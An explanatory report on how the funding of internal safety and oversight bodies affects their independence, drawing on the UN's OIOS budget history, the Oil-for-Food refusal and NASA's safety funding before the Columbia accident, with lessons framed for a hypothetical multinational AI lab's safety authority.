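# Ring-fenced budgets and funding independence for safety bodies inside international organizations

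## What does it mean for a safety body to be financially independent?

International organizations often contain safety bodies, which are units that inspect, audit or can halt the organization's own work. Auditors go through the accounts, investigators take up complaints about staff, and in some technical organizations safety engineers can stop a test or a launch. A safety body's salaries come from the budget of the organization it can stop or embarrass, so the people with the most reason to dislike its findings also have a say in how many inspectors it can hire next year. The usual remedy is a ring-fenced budget, meaning money that only the safety body may spend and that nobody else can cut or move without a special procedure.

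The problem would be especially serious in a joint AI lab, a proposed organization in which several states would develop frontier AI together. Suppose the lab had an internal safety authority that could inspect and stop training runs. Each time the authority used that power, the lab's director would lose weeks of work and the member states might fall behind outside rivals. The director and the member states would also control the authority's money and its compute, the processing capacity needed to train, run and test models. Without compute, even a fully staffed team of inspectors could test very little. No direct precedent for such a lab exists, so the evidence has to come from other organizations. The United Nations is a good place to start because its budget rules are public and its financial problems are well documented.

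### From dues to surplus

The UN's main internal safety body is the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits, evaluates and investigates the Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. Its regular-budget funding follows the steps in the UN's financial regulations (United Nations, 2013). The regulations assume two-year budgets, and the UN now approves its regular budget annually, but the order of the steps is the same.

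The General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, sets the scale of assessments, which determines the share of the budget that each state owes. These dues are called assessed contributions. The scale has no entry for safety bodies, but it affects them because it determines which states would leave the largest gaps in the budget if they refused to pay. States can also make voluntary contributions. If the donor names a purpose, the money goes into a separate fund for that purpose, and a safety body that relies on such a fund depends on the donor's goodwill.

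The next stage is the budget request. Heads of department write proposals in the detail management prescribes, and the Secretary-General decides what goes to the member states. Management can quietly trim a safety body's request at this stage, before any state has seen it. The same United Nations regulations give the International Court of Justice more control over its request. The Court prepares its own proposals in consultation with the Secretary-General, who then passes them to the Assembly with any comments he wishes to make.

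OIOS has no such privilege. In autumn 2025 the Secretariat was short of cash and set reduction targets for all its departments. *Internal oversight* (2025), by the Independent Audit Advisory Committee (IAAC), reports that the revised request for OIOS was 41 posts lower, a cut of 15.5 per cent from 264. The IAAC consists of five outside experts who review the OIOS work plan and budget. Internal audit lost 21 of its 113 posts. The cut was in line with cuts elsewhere in the organization, and nothing suggests that it was meant to punish the auditors, but a manager who wanted to punish them could cut their posts in the same way.

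Expert committees then review the request. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) examines all of it, and the Independent Audit Advisory Committee (IAAC) sends its advice on OIOS through the ACABQ. The committees can recommend a cut or decline to oppose one, but neither can grant or refuse funding. By October 2025, the IAAC had already supported the larger OIOS budget. It did not object to the cuts, though it wrote that it remained concerned about their effect on investigations and that OIOS might need more money later.

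The member states then negotiate the budget in the Fifth Committee, where they all have a seat, and the General Assembly votes on it. A state that resents an inspection can press for a lower figure during the negotiations, or trade away the safety body's posts for something it wants more. For 2026, the Assembly approved about $3.45 billion (Scoop, *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026*, 2025) and largely accepted the Secretary-General's plan to cut funding by 15 per cent and staff by nearly 19 per cent.

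The vote produces an appropriation, which is permission to spend up to a given sum on given purposes. Before a unit can commit any of it, management has to release it through an allotment, and hiring requires a further authorization against an approved list of posts. So management, which shaped the request, can also restrict spending after the vote, as a national case shows. According to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from the Washington campaign group CREW, the White House budget office decided not to release any fiscal 2026 funding to the council that serves the US government's inspectors general. The council could not operate without that release, even though it had money available in its own revolving account.

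Slow hiring can weaken a safety body much as withholding money does, but it attracts less attention. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* urges the US Congress to watch for posts that the administration deliberately leaves empty, as well as for money it does not spend. Vacancies, whatever their cause, have also long held back the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). It used to plan its audits as if every post were filled, and it consistently finished fewer than it planned.

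A safety body's budget also depends on member states paying their dues, and many pay late or not at all. Dues to the UN are payable within 30 days of the Secretary-General's request or on 1 January, whichever is later, and a Working Capital Fund, also supplied by member states, covers the gap until it runs out. Unpaid dues reached a record $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and arrears across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two tribunals exceed $6.5 billion, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) attributes the shortfall largely to the United States, which has withheld billions of dollars, and to late payment by China. In a letter to member states, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (2025) said that more than 15 per cent of dues had arrived in December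 2024, too late to use properly, and that the UN had carried out only 92 per cent of that year's budget. A state can therefore vote for a safety body's budget in December and leave it short of cash the following summer, with management deciding which units go short first.

The UN rules protect OIOS best at the redeployment step, when money or posts are moved from one use to another. Management may not transfer money between sections of the budget without authorization from the General Assembly, or from the ACABQ where the Assembly has delegated the decision. This rule protects OIOS only because internal oversight has its own section, rather than being one programme inside a larger section. Such barriers also restrict the safety body. OIOS has drawn on the regular budget, the peacekeeping budget and extrabudgetary funding (money from outside the regular budget), and it could not move inspectors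 between work funded by different sources when risks changed.

Finally, the UN returns any year-end surplus, after settling outstanding bills, to member states as credits against future dues. Until 2026 it owed these credits even when the surplus existed only on paper because states had not paid their dues. The old rule would have taken nearly $300 million from the UN in 2026, close to a tenth of the budget then planned, according to The Star's *UN aims to fix budget rule cutting cash availability amid crisis* (2025). Camelli (2026), in *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works*, describes the loop that the UN's external auditors had warned about, in which non-payment forces underspending, underspending creates credits, and the credits reduce the next year's cash. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN now holds back the part of a credit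 that results from non-payment until the state has paid what it owes.

The reform only partly helps a safety body, because unspent money received in cash still goes back to the member states. If management leaves an inspector's post empty for a year, the safety body cannot spend the saved salary on inspections the following year.

### Two paymasters

These steps make a safety body depend on two parties. Management controls the request, the allotment and the pace of hiring, and can use all three without a public debate. Member states control the scale, the vote and the cash. Taking a power away from management does not always make the body more independent, because a protection against one party can give the other more power over it.

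In a hypothetical organization, the director controls a single common budget of $400 million a year, of which $20 million goes to the safety body. After the safety inspectors halt a project, the director cuts their funding by $5 million the following year. Alarmed member states then remove the safety body from the common budget so that the director can no longer take money from it. They fund it through a separate bill, divided in the same shares as their regular dues, with one large state owing a quarter.

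Now suppose the inspectors halted the large state's favourite project. Under the common budget, that state could have withheld its whole $100 million. If management had spread the shortfall evenly, the safety body would have lost $5 million and the rest of the organization, including the projects the state cares about, would have lost $95 million. Under the separate bill, the state can withhold just the $5 million meant for the safety body, which loses the same amount as before while nobody else loses anything. Ending the safety body's dependence on management has therefore let a member state do it the same harm by withholding one-twentieth as much money.

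The result depends partly on the assumption that a general shortfall is spread evenly, since a hostile director could pass more of it to the inspectors and a friendly one could shield them. The example shows a weakness of separate bills, which let a state pay for the parts of the organization it likes and skip the rest. The safety body can have its own budget line without this weakness if the organization still sends each member one bill for everything.

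### Tests and standards

The most usable test comes from a review of governance and oversight by an independent steering committee for the United Nations (2006). By this test, a safety body is operationally independent to the degree that it is free to identify the resources it needs, deploy them where it sees fit, and report as it sees fit. The committee stated that rules and mandates do not guarantee this independence. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) had a strong mandate but still failed, largely because it had to bargain for much of its money with the offices it audited.

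The committee advised the UN to separate two decisions it had mixed together: how much money the safety body should get and whose accounts should bear the cost. The head of OIOS would present one budget, based on risk and with a margin for unforeseen risks. Once the Assembly had approved it, OIOS would have complete control over the spending, and the finance department would divide the cost without OIOS's involvement. The Secretary-General adopted much of this advice in the United Nations' *Strengthening of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2007), where he proposed that OIOS write the work plan and budget, that the IAAC challenge them, and that the management department only recommend how to divide the cost.

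The 2006 test has a gap, though, because a body can be free to identify the resources it needs and still not get them. In its February 2026 report on peace operations, OIOS (2026) recorded no inappropriate limits on its scope that had impeded its work or independence. That same winter, its peacekeeping funding was set to fall by 11.7 per cent, to about $30.3 million, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026). OIOS expected to finish 41 peacekeeping audits in the year to June 2027, against 48 in a plan that assumed full staffing, and it had just taken in a record 2,051 investigation cases across all its work. It could therefore report no inappropriate limits on its scope even though it would examine fewer things and get to the risky ones later.

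The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as freedom from conditions that impair auditors' ability to do their work without bias. One situation they list as potentially impairing independence is a budget too small for the auditors to meet their responsibilities. The standards require the governing board to approve the audit budget, and the chief auditor to tell the board when resources fall short and what the consequences will be.

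This protects auditors well against management, but it depends on the board supporting them. In an international organization, the board consists of member states, some of which may have paid for the project under inspection. Even full compliance with the standard would leave the large state in the invented example with as much power as before.

The Joint Inspection Unit, a separate oversight body that covers 28 organizations in the UN system, offered a broader definition after a panel discussion in June 2026. Its *Responding to Audience Questions* defines financial independence as "adequate, predictable and protected resources" that let an oversight body do its job without undue influence. Independence may suffer if anyone can reduce the budget in a way that narrows the body's scope, affects its choice of work or discourages it from examining sensitive subjects. The Unit warns governing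 bodies as well as managers against turning budget scrutiny into interference. For its own funding, the Unit drafts proposals, the General Assembly approves a budget, and the participating organizations share the cost. This separates the size of the budget from the sharing of its cost, much as the 2006 committee wanted for OIOS.

The Joint Inspection Unit is an oversight body with an obvious interest in arguing for protected budgets, but it says that financial independence does not mean unlimited resources or exemption from budget discipline. A safety body should follow the financial rules, put its money where the risks are greatest and show what it achieved. It can also be audited without losing its independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires an external assessment of every internal audit unit at least once every five years, and the 2006 committee wanted OIOS to account for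 its spending and for the completion of its plan. A governing body may refuse a wasteful request, or shrink a safety body whose work has shrunk. The safety body's independence depends on whether the governing body could make the same cut because it disliked a finding, and whether anyone could tell which reason was behind it.

Organizations have tried five main ways to protect a safety body's budget from cuts. An assessed budget line funds the body from the dues that all members owe, under its own heading in the budget. An earmarked share gives it a fixed percentage of the budget or of contributions, so its funding does not depend on each year's negotiation. A multi-year appropriation authorizes its spending for several years at once, which makes it harder for members to respond to an unwelcome report by cutting its budget the next year. A reserve holds cash that the body can use when dues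 arrive late. Fee funding charges the supervised firms or projects for the cost of supervising them, which gives member states less control over the money but means that the body is paid by those it inspects.

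## What happens when the bodies being inspected pay the inspectors?

The fullest record of this arrangement comes from the UN's internal auditors. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) had to ask some of the offices it audited for the money to audit them. The General Assembly did not intend this when it created OIOS in 1994. It gave the office operational independence and the authority to start any audit or investigation it considered necessary, but it did not give it one unified budget. As the work grew, most of the new money came from outside the regular budget.

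The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the arrangement in 2006 and 2011. The funding history below comes from its 2011 report, *UN Internal Oversight*. Amounts are in millions of dollars per two-year budget, not adjusted for inflation.

| Budget period | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Other extrabudgetary | Total | Authorized posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
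| 1994–1995 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 110 |
| 1996–1997 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 21.2 | 124 |
| 1998–1999 | 17.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 27.9 | 132 |
| 2000–2001 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 32.1 | 155 |
| 2002–2003 | 21.4 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 40.5 | 167 |
| 2004–2005 | 23.8 | 31.7 | 8.0 | 63.4 | 255 |
| 2006–2007 | 29.8 | 43.3 | 8.1 | 81.1 | 293 |
| 2008–2009 | 35.8 | 50.4 | 14.1 | 100.2 | 344 |
| 2010–2011 | 38.9 | 48.7 | 18.0 | 105.5 | 327 |

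Over these years, the regular budget's share of the office's money fell from 59 to 37 per cent, while peacekeeping's share rose from 12 to 46 per cent. GAO had to take the peacekeeping figures from different kinds of budget document, so small changes in them mean little, but the jump after 2003 is real. The extra money paid largely for auditors and investigators in peacekeeping missions, some of whom worked on cases of sexual exploitation and abuse.

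### Thirteen sources of money

GAO's *Funding Arrangements Impede Independence of Internal Auditors* (2006) estimated the 2006–2007 budget at $85.3 million, slightly above the final figure. The regular budget supplied 37 per cent. The extrabudgetary share was 63 per cent, or $54 million, up from 30 per cent ten years earlier. This money came through 12 separate revenue streams, including the peacekeeping support account, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the staff pension fund and the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

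The 63 per cent figure makes OIOS look more dependent on its clients than it was. Three-quarters of the extrabudgetary money was for peacekeeping, which member states pay for through assessed dues, much as they pay for the regular budget. The number of auditors in each mission also followed a ratio that the peacekeeping department and the Assembly had accepted. According to OIOS's *Report of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on proposals for strengthening* (2006), a mission got one professional auditor for every $100 million in its budget, which probably left the mission's chief little room to bargain. Most of the money that clients could withhold was in the remaining $13.3 million, about 16 per cent of OIOS's total budget. OIOS, however, told the Assembly that it had to negotiate almost two-thirds of its budget with the entities it oversaw.

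OIOS could not move money from one funding source to another, so one team of auditors could run out of travel money while another team in the same division had some to spare. It also needed the Fifth Committee's approval to move a post from one city to another. When it wanted to move 11 investigation posts from New York to Vienna, to save on travel and be nearer the offices under investigation, it had to ask repeatedly over several years.

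The US State Department agreed with GAO that OIOS needed budgetary independence, but did not believe that the office's many funding sources had made it less flexible. GAO replied that the rules were plainly restrictive. A November 2006 quality review of the OIOS audit division supported GAO's view, warning that high-risk areas might get too little auditing while others got more than they needed, simply because of who was paying.

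The separately run UN funds and programmes, such as the refugee agency, had more control over OIOS. They come under the Secretary-General's authority but have their own governing boards. OIOS would propose an audit or investigation, and the head of the fund or programme would decide whether to allow it. The two sides then negotiated the terms and the price. OIOS often billed for investigations after doing the work, and the client could dispute the bill. At the time of GAO's review, clients were contesting 40 per cent of $2 million in investigation charges. Fewer than half of the entities billed since 2001 had paid in full. OIOS could not force clients to pay and had nowhere to appeal, and clients faced no consequences for ignoring a bill.

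Member states had endorsed much of this. The Assembly had given OIOS the authority to start any inquiry it thought necessary, but in January 2003 it reaffirmed that the separately run funds and programmes could decide on their own oversight arrangements and relationship with OIOS. The UN's lawyers later read the resolution to mean that OIOS needed these bodies' consent to take part in their internal oversight at all, and so that they could refuse an inquiry.

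There is less evidence that anyone deliberately used money to punish or silence the auditors. The UN Controller reviewed OIOS's budget request, and OIOS audited the Controller's department. Writing about this arrangement, OIOS admitted that it could not point to any budget cut intended to restrict its work, but argued that the arrangement was wrong even if no Controller had abused it. That seems right, though it means the complaint about the Controller concerns what could happen. With the funds and programmes, OIOS could point to unpaid bills and work it had not done.

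### The Oil-for-Food refusal

The best-known refusal concerns Iraq. In 1996 the UN and the Iraqi government set up the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to buy humanitarian goods. In May 2001 OIOS asked for two resident investigators to cover Iraq, and the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme turned the request down. Billions of dollars were later found to have gone astray. GAO's account of the refusal comes from a September 2005 report by the Independent Inquiry Committee, which the UN had set up in 2004 to investigate the programme. GAO concluded that OIOS had been unable to examine high-risk areas of the programme because programme heads could decide whether to fund internal audits.

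The missing billions should not be blamed on the lack of two investigators, though. The programme had been running for about five years when OIOS made its request, so the refusal cannot explain any earlier losses. It is also unclear how much two people could have uncovered in a programme of that size, or who would have acted on their findings. Until December 2004, OIOS audit reports went only to the Secretary-General and the heads of the audited offices, so a damaging report might have reached only the Secretary-General and the manager who had tried to keep the investigators out.

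The Independent Inquiry Committee also found faults unrelated to the refusal. According to GAO, the committee described UN oversight as disjointed and sometimes overlapping, and reported that the oversight agencies had resisted sharing their audit reports. GAO had separately complained in 2005 that limits on the scope and authority of OIOS audits kept the auditors from scrutinizing and reporting problems in the programme. Better funding would not have removed those limits.

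On the other hand, two investigators would have cost very little compared with the sums at stake, and their presence alone might have deterred some of the fraud. Nobody can say how much they would have saved. But the case does show that the managers of a very risky programme could keep investigators out by declining to pay for them, without breaking any rule.

A senior OIOS official attributed another gap to a lack of staff, telling GAO that for several years the office had not audited certain high-risk air transport contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The same official said that OIOS had never systematically audited the Secretariat's budget office. GAO also found that OIOS had no method for working out how many staff it needed, which made it harder to tell how much of the problem came from a shortage of money.

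### One budget, with the bill divided afterwards

In November 2005 the head of OIOS, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, proposed a single source of funding for the office. OIOS officials told GAO that they would have preferred a fixed percentage of the UN budget, but the plan that reached the Assembly was for a single budget based on risk. OIOS set out its version of the plan in July 2006, and the Secretary-General submitted a revised version to the Assembly in March 2007.

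Under the 2007 United Nations plan, OIOS would assess the risks in each department and estimate how many days of work each risk required. It would then turn the total into a budget, assuming that one person could work about 200 days a year. The Department of Management could check that OIOS had used the correct salary and travel costs, but could not comment on the substance. The IAAC would review the request, the Assembly would approve a figure, and management would then recommend how to divide the cost.

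The single budget would have totaled $73.9 million over two years. The regular budget would have paid $31.5 million (42.7 per cent) and the peacekeeping support account $37.3 million (50.4 per cent). The remaining $5.1 million would have come from the two tribunals, the fund for renovating UN headquarters, and some centrally run support accounts. These shares followed the existing funding pattern, but later budgets could change them as the work changed.

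Suppose OIOS had decided halfway through the budget period to move auditors costing $1 million from peacekeeping missions to headquarters. It could not have done so under the old rules, because the peacekeeping account paid their salaries, but the new plan would have let it move them at once. If the change had lasted, the next budget could have raised the regular budget's share from 42.7 per cent to about 44 per cent and lowered the peacekeeping share to match. The managers of the two accounts would have argued over the bill after the auditors had already moved.

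The plan did less about refusals. It left out about $9.2 million, or 11 per cent of the office's funding, including $5.4 million from the refugee agency and $1.4 million from the pension fund. This money came from the clients with separate governing boards or administrative arrangements, so the plan pooled the money that was already fairly secure and left OIOS to negotiate for the rest. The United Nations proposal explained that some of these clients' boards had to review the spending themselves, and that OIOS could not always know the amounts when it drew up its budget. If the single budget had covered the work without charging these clients, member states would have had to pay for it through their dues.

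A separate provision dealt with refusals more directly. If the head of OIOS certified that an unforeseen need related to an emerging risk, the Secretary-General could commit up to $8 million a year to meet it. The proposal mentioned investigations that depended on a fund's or programme's agreement to pay. The cost of two investigators for Iraq would have been well within the limit. A fund with its own board could still have withheld permission, but a manager could no longer have blocked an investigation just by saying that there was no budget for it.

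Eight million dollars a year could have added $16 million over two years to OIOS's budget of $73.9 million, an increase of more than a fifth. The Secretary-General could already commit $8 million a year for peace and security without asking the ACABQ first, and the draft resolution gave OIOS the same exemption.

### The argument in the Fifth Committee

The Fifth Committee took up the plan on 7 May 2007, and the United Nations' *Budget Committee Takes Up Revised Terms of Reference for Independent Audit Advisory Committee* (2007) summarizes the debate. The ACABQ liked the idea of a pooled budget but objected to taking the Secretary-General out of its preparation. It argued that he should present the OIOS budget like any other, because he was the chief administrative officer and OIOS was part of his Secretariat. In its view, the IAAC could protect the auditors' independence by reviewing their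 work plan and budget.

The ACABQ also saw no need for the $8 million. It thought a pooled budget would give OIOS enough flexibility and the UN's existing contingency fund could cover anything else. This was a reasonable answer to the problem of moving auditors around, but a weak one to clients who refused to pay, because those clients were outside the pool. The ACABQ said only that the clients' governing bodies needed to address the refusals to pay.

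The committee had some reason to be cautious about new money. At the end of 2005 the Assembly had authorized 39 temporary positions to strengthen OIOS. The ACABQ found that the office had used only a few of them, and had used some for purposes the Assembly had not approved. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, instead praised Ahlenius for her restraint.

Ahlenius spoke after the ACABQ's chairman but before the member states, so she could answer the committee but not the governments. She said that operational independence did not mean autonomy from the Secretariat, and that OIOS followed the same rules as everyone else and remained administratively under the Secretary-General. She wanted to end bargaining for resources in advance, and she defended approving the total first and dividing the cost afterwards, as the plan proposed. In the official summary, she did not defend the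 $8 million at any length.

Japan sided with the ACABQ. Its delegate argued that excluding the Secretary-General was more likely to damage the integrity of the budget review than to make OIOS more independent, and that a thorough examination by the IAAC would provide that independence. He also asked how OIOS, which was still introducing its risk assessment method in 2007, would carry out the assessments on which its budget was supposed to be based.

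Pakistan spoke for China and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries. The group supported operational independence in principle, but it worried that someone might use the IAAC to undermine the authority of the Assembly or of OIOS itself. It wanted the IAAC to be purely advisory, with no operational role in the OIOS budget. It said that management's part in preparing the budget needed careful thought, and it asked for more detail on how the contingency fund could meet unforeseen needs. It agreed with the ACABQ that the Secretary-General should submit a revised plan. Cuba, a member of the group, opposed the $8 million outright.

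Japan was willing to leave the Secretary-General in charge of the budget request because the IAAC would protect the auditors' independence, but the Group of 77 wanted the IAAC to have no real power over the budget. If both got their way, management would still control the request, and the body meant to restrain it could only give advice.

Switzerland made the clearest case for the Secretary-General's original plan. Its delegate said that an organization under audit should have no influence over its auditor's funding, and that the Assembly should decide how much risk it was willing to accept and fund OIOS accordingly. The United States also preferred the Secretary-General's plan but was willing to discuss the ACABQ's version.

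### What the Assembly adopted

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference for the Independent Audit Advisory Committee* (2007) without a vote on 29 June, approving the IAAC's terms of reference and membership criteria. It moved OIOS's management consulting work to the Department of Management, along with $601,400 from the internal oversight section of the budget. It also asked the Secretary-General to build a proper system of risk management and internal control, and to include proposals for strengthening OIOS in his report on that system.

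According to GAO, the Assembly asked for revised, pooled funding arrangements instead of adopting the single budget. It based the request on a passage of the ACABQ's report in which the ACABQ also saw no need for the $8 million. So the Assembly postponed the pool and, in effect, turned down the emergency money. No state had to vote, so the outcome does not show which states would have blocked a stronger version.

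The IAAC was OIOS's main gain from the reform. In 2005 the Assembly decided to create the committee, according to the United Nations' *Legislative Mandate*, but left its terms for later. Its five members took up their posts in January 2008 and first met the following month. The committee compares the budget OIOS requests with the one the Secretary-General proposes, then advises the Assembly. Management can still cut the request, but the member states are more likely to hear about it.

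In some years the IAAC told the Assembly that OIOS needed more money, and in others that it had enough or even too much. In 2009 it criticized the office's risk assessments for ignoring the precautions that departments had already taken, which made the risks, and therefore the need for auditors, look larger than they were. This record probably made the IAAC's support more persuasive when it did back a request. But it could only advise, as the cuts of 2025 and 2026 showed.

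### What remained in 2011

By 2011 OIOS's two-year funding had grown to $105.5 million, but it still came from the regular budget, peacekeeping and extrabudgetary sources. GAO counted its 2006 recommendation on reliable funding as not fully implemented. Extrabudgetary money other than peacekeeping was the part of the budget most open to negotiation with clients. The reform was supposed to reduce that problem, but afterwards this money grew from $8.1 million in 2006–2007 to $18 million, and from 10 per cent of the total to 17 per cent.

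OIOS had written agreements with only seven of its separately run clients. The IAAC did not review those agreements, and its chairman told GAO that it had no authority to settle funding disputes with the clients' governing bodies. The refugee agency had followed its 2001 agreement with a letter in 2007, but no longer regarded the letter as valid. Six smaller bodies, including the United Nations University and the secretariat of the convention against desertification, gave OIOS no money for audits.

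OIOS had audited five of those six anyway. Together they received eight audits between 2006 and June 2011, compared with 118 for the refugee agency. That gap is weak evidence that payment led to more audits, because the six were small and the refugee agency is large and works in dangerous places. The International Court of Justice, listed as a paying client, received no audits in that period. OIOS officials said that limited money from clients had not hindered their audits, because better planning let them concentrate on the greatest risks. But GAO concluded that having to negotiate each agreement might still limit what OIOS could examine.

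The office serves mostly the same bodies today. OIOS's *Who we are* lists the refugee agency, the environment programme, the human settlements programme and the pension fund among the separately run bodies it serves. The list does not show whether they still pay on the 2011 terms, but they still have their own administration and, in several cases, their own boards, which is why they were left out of the single budget in 2007.

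OIOS also had a staff shortage that no funding formula would have solved. In July 2011, 62 of its 327 authorized posts (19 per cent) were vacant, and the vacancy rate among investigators assigned to peacekeeping was 30 per cent. The UN's external auditors found that staff shortages had kept the internal audit division from completing its planned work in 2008 and 2009.

OIOS officials blamed the vacancies on recruitment rather than money. The UN required a separate advertisement for each vacancy, and each internal promotion left another post to fill lower down. Jobs in remote peacekeeping missions were hard to fill, and the UN's new online hiring system worked badly. Two of the three divisions also went without a director for long periods, in one case for five years, while Ahlenius and the Secretary-General disagreed over who should have the final say on senior appointments. Her successor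 accepted the normal procedure, and the Secretary-General approved her candidates in 2011. A single budget would have let OIOS move its inspectors around more freely, but it would not have filled the vacancies.

### Sharing the cost without a veto

Organizations can pay for their own inspectors without being able to refuse individual inspections. For example, the organizations that the Joint Inspection Unit inspects share the cost of a single budget that the Assembly approves. An organization that expects a critical report can dispute the findings, pay late or press for a smaller budget next time, but it cannot stop the inspection by withholding payment, because inspections are not billed separately.

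The 2007 plan for OIOS used the accounting method that UN organizations already applied to jointly financed activities. It did not extend the method to clients with separate boards, though the Unit's history suggests that such boards can accept a common inspector. According to GAO, the governing bodies of all participating organizations except the International Atomic Energy Agency had formally adopted the Unit as a subsidiary organ. To bring OIOS's remaining clients into a single budget, the UN would have needed their boards to agree in advance to pay a share of whatever total the Assembly approved, after which it could have stopped asking their managers for permission for each audit.

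Shared funding does not guarantee that inspectors have enough resources. In 2006 the Joint Inspection Unit had a mandate to conduct investigations, but its senior officials told GAO that it lacked the capacity to do so.

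## How have technical projects paid for their own safety staff?

NASA, the US space agency, funded its safety staff mostly from the programmes they reviewed, much as the UN funded some of its auditors. But NASA's safety engineers had to judge whether a spacecraft was fit to fly, and the programme that paid them usually had a launch date to meet.

On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch and breached the heat shield on the left wing. The board that investigated the accident gave NASA's organization and history as much weight as the foam, and part of its argument concerned who paid for safety work.

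### Buying safety

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the arrangement to the early 1960s, when the human spaceflight programme paid for NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. By 1963 the office no longer appeared on the organization charts. The Board did not explain why, so this is weak evidence that the programme underfunded its own inspectors. For the next few years, contractors and project offices ran their own risk assessments.

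In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices at headquarters and at its human spaceflight centres, but their funding stayed tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of the programmes. NASA created one at headquarters that July, but safety staff at centres such as Johnson in Houston and Marshall in Alabama still depended on programme money.

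GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) reports that NASA planned to spend over $500 million on safety and quality that year, mostly on contractors checking their own products. The safety organizations at NASA's centres, which were supposed to provide the independent check, had about $124 million. More than 90 per cent of that came from the offices whose projects they oversaw, or from the headquarters offices supervising those projects. The safety organization at the Marshall Space Flight Center had $13.4 million, of which the headquarters safety office supplied just $1.1 million, all for specific tasks.

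Officials at Johnson told GAO that the Space Station project office had badly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money. They made up part of the difference with other funds they controlled, which paid for what they called a "minimal" programme. Johnson's safety director wrote that whoever controls the funds "also determines the content of the activity." But safety managers at the Goddard centre had never had trouble getting money, and they thought that project managers, who were responsible for safety, should pay for overseeing it.

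GAO wanted the headquarters safety office to hold a single budget for all this oversight. NASA refused, arguing that project managers might feel less responsible for safety if someone else paid for it, and that competing for money made the safety offices set priorities. NASA also said a central budget would need many more staff to run. GAO doubted this because $124 million was a small part of a $12.3 billion research and development budget.

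The worry about responsibility was more serious, because a project manager is usually the person best placed to fix a dangerous part. But GAO proposed moving only the money for checking on managers. The projects would still have funded the contractors' own safety work, which cost far more. GAO lists both of its recommendations as closed and not implemented.

A 2001 report by NASA's inspector general, carried by SpaceNews (2001), shows that the Shuttle programme was still funding its own safety staff. The safety office at Johnson Space Center received $16 million from parts of the programme, including the orbiter and the external tank. The programme's business office could not produce documents to support that figure. The safety office's Shuttle division had 22 civil servants and 120 contractors.

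Two years later, the Board described programmes as "buying" safety services from the centres. A programme with a tight budget could afford less checking, even though the shortage of money might be a reason to check more.

### What the Board recommended

The Board told NASA to establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority, "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them." A waiver is permission to fly with something that does not meet a requirement. The Shuttle had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

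The new authority would set the technical standards for the Shuttle and be the only body able to grant waivers. It would run the hazard reporting systems, study risks in the whole vehicle and its parts, and decide which events counted as anomalies. It would independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch and approve the terms for recertifying the ageing fleet.

The Board wrote that the authority "should be funded directly from NASA Headquarters" and "should have no connection to or ..." These are separate protections, because an engineer paid by headquarters might still be lenient about a problem if her job included keeping the launch on time.

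In a second recommendation, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said the existing headquarters safety office should have direct authority over the whole Shuttle safety organization and be "independently resourced." The Board expected NASA to become less vigilant as memories of the accident faded, so it wanted a detailed plan for these changes before the next flight and annual progress reports to Congress as part of the budget review.

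Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, explained the idea to Congress at a hearing in September 2003 (House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003). The authority would be inside NASA but outside the Shuttle programme. It would need new staff, and NASA would have to ask Congress to help pay them.

### How much did the money matter?

Programme funding could have weakened the safety staff by leaving them without enough people and tools to do their own analysis, or by making them afraid to upset the people who paid them. Gehman made the second argument at the House Committee on Science hearing, where he said that the Shuttle programme funded all the engineers, so they were not going to tell their boss he was in trouble.

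There is better evidence that programme funding leaves safety staff short of resources than that it makes them keep quiet. Safety staff were largely silent at the main meetings during Columbia's flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed their lack of capability and resources independent of the programme. In committee they faced people who almost always had more information and more analysts. But the Board's chapter on organizational causes identifies no safety engineer who kept quiet to protect a budget. In 1990 GAO had likewise found no case in which programme funding had made safety work less effective, though it thought this could happen.

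Rank and culture explain a good deal of what went wrong. Engineers assessing the foam strike wanted pictures of the orbiter in space, but Shuttle managers, who had already decided that foam was a maintenance problem, turned them down. Other engineers exchanged worried e-mails that never reached the team managing the mission. At Johnson, one official represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at critical points, and was expected to assess his own activities independently, a conflict that a different source of money would not have fixed.

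Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Committee on Science, argued at its hearing that a blank cheque to NASA would not have changed how managers handled the request for pictures. He was partly defending Congress, which had approved the tight budgets, but he was probably right. The Board's recommendation, however, was about who controlled the money rather than how much NASA had. A blank cheque to the Shuttle programme would have left the safety staff just as dependent on the programme as before.

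Funding does not easily explain why outside advisory groups also failed to raise concerns about the foam, since they did not depend on the Shuttle programme for their income in the way the centres' safety staff did. Gehman said this had struck the Board forcefully. Independent funding may make it easier to report a problem, but it does not ensure that anyone notices the problem.

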